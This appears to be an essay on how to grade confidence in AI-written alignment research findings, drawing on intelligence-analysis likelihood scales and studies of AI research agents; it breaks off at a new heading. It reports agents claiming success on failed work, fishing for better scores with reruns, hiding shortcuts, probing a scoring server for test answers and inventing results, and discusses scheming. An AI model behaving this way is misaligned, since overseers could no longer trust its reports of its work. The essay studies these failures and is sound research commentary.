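# Confidence grading standards for AI-generated research findings in alignment work

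## What a confidence statement about a research finding must tell the reader

Confidence grading means stating explicitly how strongly a reader should believe a finding, and on what grounds. US intelligence analysts grade their judgements this way, as do medical panels that turn clinical studies into treatment guidelines, many of them using a system called GRADE. Alignment research now needs confidence grading too, because AI systems have begun to run its experiments and write up the results.

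Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from those intentions. The divergence can be trivial, as when a chatbot advises someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic, or serious, as when a model lies to serve a deeper goal. Researchers test models for such behaviour and look for training methods that remove it.

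### What a research agent does and leaves behind

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents, all built on Anthropic's model Claude, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem mirrors humans supervising machines cleverer than themselves. To test an idea, an agent writes the code, trains the model and sends the model's answers on held-back examples to a scoring server. The server returns the share of the performance gap that the method has closed, where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as a strong model trained on the correct labels. The agent posts the finding and its code to a forum that the other agents read, then tries something else. One idea, which scored 0.68,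 was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples about which the weak model was surest, and then on the whole set. Within five days the best method had reached 0.97. Two of the human authors had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached only 0.23.

*Beyond the Text* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI research agents, treats an agent's output as a research document paired with a code repository. The document is the write-up, in which the agent reports what it did, found and concluded. The code, logs, data and configuration files from the experiment are its artifacts. A write-up consists of claims, and a claim is one checkable statement together with its scope, meaning the models, tasks and conditions it covers. "The method closes 68% of the gap on this chat dataset, with these two models" is a claim, but "The method works" is not yet one because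 nobody could say what result would count against it.

### Four things inside "we are confident"

If a write-up ends with "we are confident that the method works", a reader could take that to be about the size of the effect, the likelihood that the claim is true, the quality of the evidence, or the scope of the claim. A finding can rate high on any one of these and low on the others.

The size of an effect is the easiest to confuse with certainty. A driver may be certain that one petrol station is cheaper than another and still not cross town for it, because the difference is a penny a litre. Similarly, a training method can have a real effect that is too small to matter.

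Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, given as a number or a word with a defined meaning. It doesn't measure the size of an effect. For example, a 70% chance of rain doesn't indicate how much rain will fall, because drizzle and downpours both count as rain.

A probability also doesn't show how good the grounds for it are. Someone might give a 50% chance both to heads on a coin that has come up heads in about half of a thousand tosses and to a win for one of two tennis players they have never heard of. News that one player has a sore wrist would change the tennis estimate at once, while hardly anything would change the estimate for the coin. Both established grading systems rate the grounds on a separate scale, which does not give a probability. Intelligence analysts rate their analytic confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the information and reasoning behind a judgement.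 GRADE has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) for the certainty of evidence, which is how well a body of evidence supports a stated conclusion.

A confidence statement must give a finding's scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), a well-known satirical trial with a serious purpose, shows why. Twenty-three people jumped from a parked aeroplane or helicopter, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachutes made no difference. That finding is true of parked aircraft, but applying it to aircraft in flight would be fatal.

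The weak-to-strong experiment had a milder version of the same problem. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' better ideas, which had scored 0.78, with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained half a point on the held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. They suspect their implementation was partly at fault. Even so, a reader who had taken 0.78 as a fact about the method in general would have been misled, even though nothing was wrong with the measurement. A confidence statement for this result should also address the quality of the evidence separately, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so a high score partly reflects many attempts at the same test.

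### Calibration and overclaiming

Checking an agent's stated likelihoods requires the outcomes of many claims. If an agent gives one claim an 80% probability and the claim turns out false, that is weak evidence against the agent, since one in five such claims should be false. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% turn out to be true.

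Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, ran this check on almost 13 million US rain forecasts, comparing them with what fell at 734 weather stations. One commercial provider's next-day forecasts for the warm half of the year gave an average 26% chance of rain, but rain fell on about 32% of the days. Those forecasts were too low on average, so they could not have been calibrated. Bickel and colleagues add that calibration matters when users take probabilities at face value, as most users of a rain forecast probably do, since few would know how to correct the figures.

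Confidence grades need to be calibrated, but they also need to separate the claims that will hold up from those that won't. If 60% of a research agent's claims hold up, the agent could assign 60% confidence to every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but its grades wouldn't help a reader decide which claims to rely on.

An overclaim is a claim stronger, broader or more certain than its evidence supports. Unlike poor calibration, which is a property of many statements taken together, an overclaim can occur in a single sentence, and a reader can often catch it by comparing the sentence with the artifacts, without waiting to learn whether the claim is true. The difference between an overclaim and a supported claim is sometimes a word or two. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026, describes agents that searched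 for training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. The paper version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This title drops "Reliably" and covers only failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure. The headline results are the same in both versions, and the narrower title is easier to defend.

### Why errors in alignment research are hard to catch

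In most sciences an overclaim does limited damage, because work that builds on it fails and the field corrects itself. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research cannot count on this correction. It warns that even if AI agents don't sabotage the research, their honest mistakes could persuade a developer that a dangerous model is safe.

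A safety assessment combines many findings into an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be dangerous. The danger considered here is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers cannot responsibly test for scheming by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for a property they cannot measure directly. Proxies include scores on honesty tests, readings from a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the proxy result implies about the model that people will actually use.

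Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in that judgement. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A mathematical proof is crisp, because experts agree on whether it succeeds. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, people recognise a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one. The dangerous tasks, which they call hard to supervise, are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers share a bias, adding reviewers doesn't remove it. As a precedent, they cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Physicists corrected the error because they could test their hypotheses. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where testing is harder. In alignment, researchers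 may learn that a safety assessment was over-optimistic only after a misaligned model is deployed, when the harm could be irreversible.

The historical cases show that whole fields misjudge evidence, but they don't show how often alignment researchers misread their proxies. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something blatantly deceptive. Their argument is strongest for systems more capable than the people checking them, where methods that work today may stop working.

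They also argue that errors in AI-written research are likely to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train agents on human approval, which rewards work that looks right. This training removes mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers used to human work aren't in the habit of looking for this. Future solutions could rest on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all. Reviewers will hurry when they have too many write-ups to check. And because agents share training data and often the same underlying model, they may make the same errors, which matters most when someone combines many findings.

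Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to spot, but say only that AI-written research may contain more errors than comparable human work even after human review. The weak-to-strong experiment provides some evidence of unfamiliar mistakes. Some agents learned the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. Wen and colleagues report that they had predicted neither this nor the agents' other shortcuts. They did catch the shortcuts, though, and found the agents' legitimate ideas much quicker to understand and verify than to invent. So far there is evidence that AI errors can be surprising, but not that they are undetectable.

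In reply, Chen and colleagues accept in the Anthropic study of August 2026 that automation can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, but argue that their own task is different. Deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and several other failures already have public benchmarks, so the researchers can fix the test in advance and use the score to decide whether a remedy worked, without open-ended human judgement. On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

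The reply is a good one for claims about scores, but it does not support the further claim that a model with a better score is safer in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that their results may not carry over to research without such benchmarks. Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. Their check that a remedy had not damaged a model's general abilities would allow a drop of up to roughly 11 points on a capability test, so someone still has to decide what a pass means. A confidence statement for this kind of work must therefore grade the score separately from the inference drawn from it, since the two will often deserve quite different grades.

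### Who uses the grades

A reviewer of a single write-up needs each claim to have its own confidence grade and a stated scope, so they can compare it with the artifacts. They can't do this with one overall grade of "high confidence" at the end.

For a team choosing what to replicate, a low grade can be a reason to look closer. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. Testing a large claimed effect with thin evidence may be the best use of the team's next experiment, while a small effect with solid evidence can wait. The team can only sort claims this way if the write-up reports effect size and quality of evidence separately.

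Whoever decides on deployment usually sees a safety assessment and few of the experiments behind it, so they have little choice but to take its numbers at face value. People currently assemble most of these assessments, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of that work, including choosing what to measure. If an assessment puts the chance of scheming at 1%, but one in ten of the models that receive that figure schemes, the developer has taken on ten times the risk it agreed to.

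## How AI research agents overstate their results

Studies of research agents in 2026 describe four kinds of overclaim. An agent may declare success on work that failed, present a weak result as a substantive finding, draw a conclusion wider than its test, or leave out failures and shortcuts that would change a reader's mind. These need different checks. An experiment's raw output will usually expose a false success, but an omission may leave no trace in the write-up, so someone has to search the logs for it.

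### Declaring success on failed work

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from conception to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the papers. Three of the four attempts failed. Trehan and Chopra write that the models "consistently reported success despite clear failures".

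The one attempt that produced a paper tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The idea was that a jailbreak would make the model's answers inconsistent. Some of the experiment's outputs were too broken to use as data, and some results were not statistically significant. People had to find both problems, and the first automatic draft of the paper still played down its limitations. However, when the detection method failed, one of the agents changed the project's aim to explaining why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper after two rounds of human editing.

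Trehan and Chopra trace the false successes to the evaluating agent's reliance on the coding agent's reports of its experiments instead of the raw logs. Any optimism in those reports carried over into the evaluation and then into the paper. Claude added more optimism at the writing stage, calling work "the first ever paper" in its area regardless of the results.

The evaluation did sometimes work. In another attempt, a coding error fed a learning system zeros instead of its rewards, and the baseline method scored 95% below established benchmarks. The evaluating agent concluded that the experiment was not a valid test. Trehan and Chopra studied only four attempts, so they could describe these patterns but could not say how common they are.

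In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early on large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that it had finished. Its final message often contained a long list of completed work, sometimes with check marks. Yet if Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it hadn't. Greenblatt is describing his own experience and gives no counts, and he says his tasks were harder and less supervised than most people's.

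### Presenting weak results as findings

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The graders had therefore spent months on the question, and the agent couldn't look up the answer.

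They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The other was about building an alarm that goes off when a model for spreadsheet-like data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for experiments, and web access.

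The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors then rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

The personality agent based its paper on five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, an author of the original study, wrote that these looked hand-picked and that the results did not extend when the agent later tested ten. The main measurement was also weak, because a model that had learned only a trait's vocabulary would have scored well. After training a model on formal text, for example, the agent scored its formality by counting words from a list of formal words.

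In both runs, the agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-made or artificial data, then wrote up the failures as findings. Kirgis and colleagues call these results underpowered, meaning the experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect even if one existed. A negative result from such an experiment is therefore only weak evidence that there is no effect.

The agents had plenty of warning about the work's weaknesses. Each could consult a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also made many of the objections that the human experts later raised, describing the five traits as "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". The agents passed some of this on to the researchers. At the original deadline, they reported that their own reviewer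 rated the work a weak reject, and they listed what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them an extra day.

The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest, but they did not redesign the experiments. Africa found the resulting text so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, praised its candour about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score. Readers can learn from a caveat that the evidence is weak, but the caveat doesn't make the evidence stronger, and they can easily miss it if the original claim is still in the introduction.

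### Drawing conclusions wider than the test

The alarm paper's introduction overstated what its agent had found. The agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal for an alarm. Ruling out six approaches doesn't show that no such signal exists, and Nguyen called the conclusion "a huge leap".

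The agent's own reviewer made the same objection, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The objection was correct, but the paper presented the overclaim as a main contribution.

The paper also recommended an alternative alarm that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

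The instructions may be partly to blame, since they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the tests went badly. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their results and caught all five cases before the final draft.

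Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have biased their reading of the logs. But the team found no deception in the logs, which counts against the idea that they were looking for the worst. An agent can therefore overclaim badly even when it reports every experiment it ran.

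### Leaving out failures and shortcuts

A test by the research group Epoch AI found agents that left things out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

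On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several runs overstates how well the method works. If someone runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best score, that score will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Both agents recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements,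 and Sol's didn't mention them.

Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based their methods on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes this kind of overclaim hard to catch. A reader could check every sentence, find little wrong, and still come away believing that the agent had invented something useful.

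Greenblatt found that when Opus 4.5 was asked to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (a model that has learned that A is B often can't tell you that B is A), it often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. Greenblatt also found that models tended to skip the trickier parts, where it was hard to see at a glance whether they had done the work. Some write-ups had a limitations section that touched on the gap but didn't make clear that the agent had simply skipped the work.

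### How common these problems are

The best figures come from a much larger study, *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which ran an automated research system for 417 hours. The system wrote 166 papers about AI at a cost of roughly $1,120 each. Safety and alignment was the largest topic it chose for itself, with 13 papers. Volunteers with peer review experience then wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, with instructions to check the papers' claims against the code, logs and raw data.

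| Problem | Share of reviews that mention it |
|---|---|
| Too few datasets or subject areas tested | 46.8% |
| Flawed experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or hidden bad runs | 22.7% |
| Overinterpreted results | 17.7% |
| Numbers or statements that contradict each other | 13.1% |
| Invented methods or baselines | 7.8% |
| Fabricated results | 7.4% |
| Invented citations | 5.7% |

A paper that tests one dataset and says so plainly is not overclaiming. But reviewers often judged the experiments too thin for the paper's central claim, even though they had guidelines not to penalise short papers. They recorded a formal integrity violation for 39 papers, 28% of those reviewed.

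Tang and colleagues had designed FARS to prevent much of this. One agent decided what the evidence could support before another started writing. The system then checked the numbers against the experiment's files and looked for overstated claims. The study didn't include a version of FARS without these safeguards, so it can't show whether they missed many problems or kept the papers from being considerably worse.

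The percentages are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. They are percentages of reviews, not papers, and 45 of the papers had only one reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the reviewers' comments into categories. I would therefore put more weight on how the problems rank than on their exact rates.

Reviewers who rely on the paper alone are likely to miss some of this. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewing service, gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0 out of 10, while the volunteers gave them 3.2. It was also the most lenient reviewer in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that nobody should trust this reviewer on its own. Greenblatt has seen AI reviewers wrongly conclude from a write-up that an agent had achieved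 something, occasionally even when they had instructions to look for that exact type of cheating.

### Comparison with human authors

Human researchers also overstate their results. In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look beneficial when the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials with nonsignificant main results in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010). They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles.

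Comparing that 58% with the 17.7% for overinterpretation in FARS doesn't show whether agents overinterpret more or less often than people do. Boutron and colleagues searched systematically for spin, and only in trials with disappointing results, where the temptation to spin is strongest. The FARS reviewers read papers of every kind and mentioned whatever struck them.

People who study AI agents can also overstate their results. The title of a 2026 essay by members of the shadow evaluation team, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is a general claim based on two research questions. The subtitle, "Early evidence from two case studies", is closer to what the team found.

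Human researchers are usually tempted to present a null result as a positive one, or not to publish it. The agents in the shadow evaluations instead reported their null results willingly but exaggerated them, turning "these attempts failed" into "this can't work". A reviewer looking only for inflated successes could miss this.

Agents also overclaim after recording a correct assessment, as with Fable 5's remark about fishing or the alarm agent's own review. Human researchers may well have the same private doubts, but they don't leave a transcript of them. Someone checking an agent's work can look for these doubts in the transcript, which reviewers of human papers can't do.

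### Whether newer models do better

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, fairly point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They set large groups of agents to work on problems in optimisation theory and physical science, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and most on the newest models then available. They found no major scientific error in the part of the output that they had checked, but estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. A computer had verified some results as formal proofs. These findings are encouraging for work of this kind, where a proof either passes or doesn't, but less informative about alignment experiments, which rarely end in a proof.

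Researchers who compared older and newer models on similar work found partial improvement. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started, though it still left some work unfinished. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that are equally hard relative to what the models can do, but was much less hopeful about work that even experts struggle to check.

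Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent clearly improved on Opus 4.8 by finding and using a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but its experiments were still underpowered.

Epoch AI also gave its task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO", but it presented its method without mentioning SDPO or saying that the method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up on it after several bad experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that had contributed little to its score.

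## Stating likelihood and confidence as intelligence analysts do

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

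Someone who reads in a research agent's write-up that a method "may well generalise" cannot tell, any more than the chairman could, how likely the writer meant. US intelligence agencies have tried several ways to fix this problem since 1951, and they have had more success with likelihood than with confidence.

### Kent's table

Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay of 1964, described an attempt to give such words fixed meanings. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up, because their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them anyway. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades:

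| Phrase | Midpoint | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for important matters on which nobody could estimate the odds, and banned adjectives in front of it. Kent pointed out that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any of them to win, however poor its chances. The word therefore doesn't help anyone decide how to bet, and "serious possibility" sounds more helpful but isn't.

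Some of Kent's other complaints also apply to scientific papers. Writers often say that something "appears" true or that evidence "suggests" it, but rarely say how strongly. They also combine hedges without considering the effect. If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it likely" would mean only 56%, which few writers intend.

Kent also saw a problem with the table. Its correct phrase for a 30% chance is "probably not", which can lead readers to stop worrying even when the possible outcome is terrible and deserves attention. Kent advised adding a few more words in such cases. The same advice applies to a write-up that says a model is "unlikely" to sabotage its user's work.

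Kent called the colleagues who resisted the table "poets". They thought it gave ordinary language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meanings however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent conceded the point about readers and stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary. The editors who introduced a later copy of Kent's essay remark that his efforts to put numbers on judgements "did not prevail".

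### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, did adopt the table and printed it inside the covers of its estimates. The DIA then tried using numbers in the judgements themselves. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to senior Pentagon officials who had grown tired of phrases such as "it is believed". From January 1976, selected DIA reports gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter, A, B or C, for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

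The DIA asked 750 readers of one of the reports what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they said gave them more confidence in the information and in the DIA's judgement. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in that series and dropped the letters.

The approval of 128 self-selected readers is weak evidence that percentages helped. The numbers increased trust, which is slightly worrying because the agency was not consistently tracking whether its judgements came true. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote these reports, later named inconsistent tracking and poor training among the reasons why the percentages did not always work well.

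The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer in some form. Marchio found no document that explains why they stopped, but the officials who had wanted them were leaving. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement.

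### Directive 203

Interest revived after the US invaded Iraq in 2003 and failed to find the weapons of mass destruction that its intelligence agencies had described. In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out how to express it in a 2007 directive. In 2015, ODNI replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It has seven bands of likelihood, each with two equivalent terms.

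| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to take all their terms from one column. Those who mix columns must note that the paired terms mean the same thing, so that readers don't infer a difference between "likely" and "probable".

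Using a word instead of a number loses some information, but most of the error comes from readers and writers defining the word differently. If an agent's probabilities range evenly from 1% to 99% and readers always assume the middle of the band, they will be off by about 5 points on average and never by more than 12.5. Kent's board members, who didn't share definitions, were as much as 60 points apart.

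The directive also requires analysts to explain their uncertainty. They should note its causes, such as old information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the question, and how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are observations that would make them more or less certain. In the earlier drift-alarm study, the agent tried six approaches and declared that none could work. Using this format, it could have written that a seventh approach was unlikely to work, that its uncertainty came mainly from the narrow range of signals it had tried, and that one success on real data would change the judgement.

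Other parts of the directive suit research. Analysts must separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and tell readers when a judgement differs from an earlier one. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. This matters for agents that respond to criticism by adding caveats until readers can't tell what they found.

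Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If someone writes "we have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely", a reader may combine the two ratings into one vague impression, or take "moderate confidence" as a probability. An analyst can instead write that an attack is unlikely, and then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate because it depends on a single source.

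ODNI has since made two technical amendments, neither of which changes the scale. A 2022 amendment concerns the official who handles complaints about biased analysis, and a later one requires annual training in the standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists Directive 203, but the list is on an archived website that the office no longer updates. According to a notice on the page, the policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so the scale could change.

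### Analytic confidence

ODNI defined every likelihood term in Directive 203 but none of the confidence levels. The directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It doesn't explain how to weigh these factors together, such as whether three good sources and one shaky assumption amount to moderate or high confidence.

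The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, has its own definitions, which Marchio reproduces. High confidence generally means the information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgement possible, or both. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or analysts have serious concerns about the source. These definitions help, but the "or" in the first could let an analyst claim high confidence on thin information by arguing that the question was easy.

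Agencies have applied confidence levels inconsistently, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University study that ODNI released in 2024. Most agencies used the same three levels and gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, so "moderate" could mean different things at different agencies. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The study gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often any of this happened.

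Senior readers were confused too, particularly when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, told analysts to put the two in separate sentences in the joint estimates and the president's daily briefing, and ODNI wrote the rule into the 2015 directive. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018. The university's researchers asked whether the agencies should clarify, rebuild or replace the levels, or leave them alone.

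Likelihood and confidence are different but not independent. The ODNI release includes two invented examples. In one, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is a plausible combination. In the other, they judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade. The researchers call this nonsensical, because anyone who doubts the evidence that much shouldn't be almost certain. A probability near 50% can have strong or weak grounds, as with the well-tested coin and the unknown tennis players, but a probability near 0 or 100% needs strong ones. A reviewer can therefore easily check an agent's write-up for claims that combine an extreme likelihood with low confidence, all of which need an explanation or a correction.

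The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that analysts should use confidence to tell readers how far a judgement could move in response to new information. By that measure, the tennis estimate deserves low confidence and the coin estimate high confidence. This meaning is more useful because it helps readers decide whether to act now or wait. In research, such a rating would show which claims another experiment could overturn.

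A judgement based on poor evidence can still be unlikely to change, though, if nobody expects better evidence. In January 2025, the CIA said it assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The agency had previously favoured neither explanation, and it added that both remained plausible. "More likely" could mean anything from 51% upwards, so the public could not tell how probable the CIA thought a research-related origin was. Readers could also easily have taken "low confidence", which described the evidence, to mean that the CIA thought a research-related origin improbable. The statement combined a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in analytic reports.

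Under Friedman and Zeckhauser's approach, the CIA could have named the evidence that would change its judgement most, such as laboratory records from Wuhan, and said how large the change would be. It would also have had to say whether it expected to see that evidence. The word "low" is much less informative than a confidence statement that covers the quality of the present evidence, how far new evidence could change the judgement, and whether such evidence is obtainable.

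### How people read probability words

Kent's board was a small, accidental experiment. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a proper survey that the CIA's journal published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

Later researchers found more agreement about what such expressions mean, at least on average. Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises their results: different populations broadly agreed about most of the expressions, but some people placed "possible" near zero and others near 50%. This supports Kent's decision not to use the word to state odds.

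People's opinions about a claim can affect how they interpret the uncertainty words attached to it. To reduce this effect, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, used claims nobody could check. For example, they told 94 people that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked what probability Maria would give. Across 14 expressions such as "likely", the typical answers rose in the expected order.

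Even when readers agree on average about what a phrase means, an individual reader can misread it. The estimates of Kent's board might have averaged a sensible 50%, but the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff had only his own reading to go on. People translate negative words such as "unlikely" into numbers less precisely than positive ones. Safety claims often use negative words because they tend to be about things that developers hope won't happen.

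Printing the numbers beside the words helps readers interpret the words as intended. Wintle and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the terms from Directive 203 and 924 online participants. When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the directive's ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range followed each term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Participants who could open the full table in another window, or see the range by moving the mouse over the word, did not do substantially better than those who saw only the words.

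Readers apparently don't look up definitions, so glossaries, including Kent's table inside the cover, do little to help them. A research agent should therefore put the range or number next to every likelihood word. Even with the numbers on the same line, about a third of interpretations fell outside the directive's range. When a claim matters, a plain percentage leaves the reader with less to interpret.

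### How language models read them

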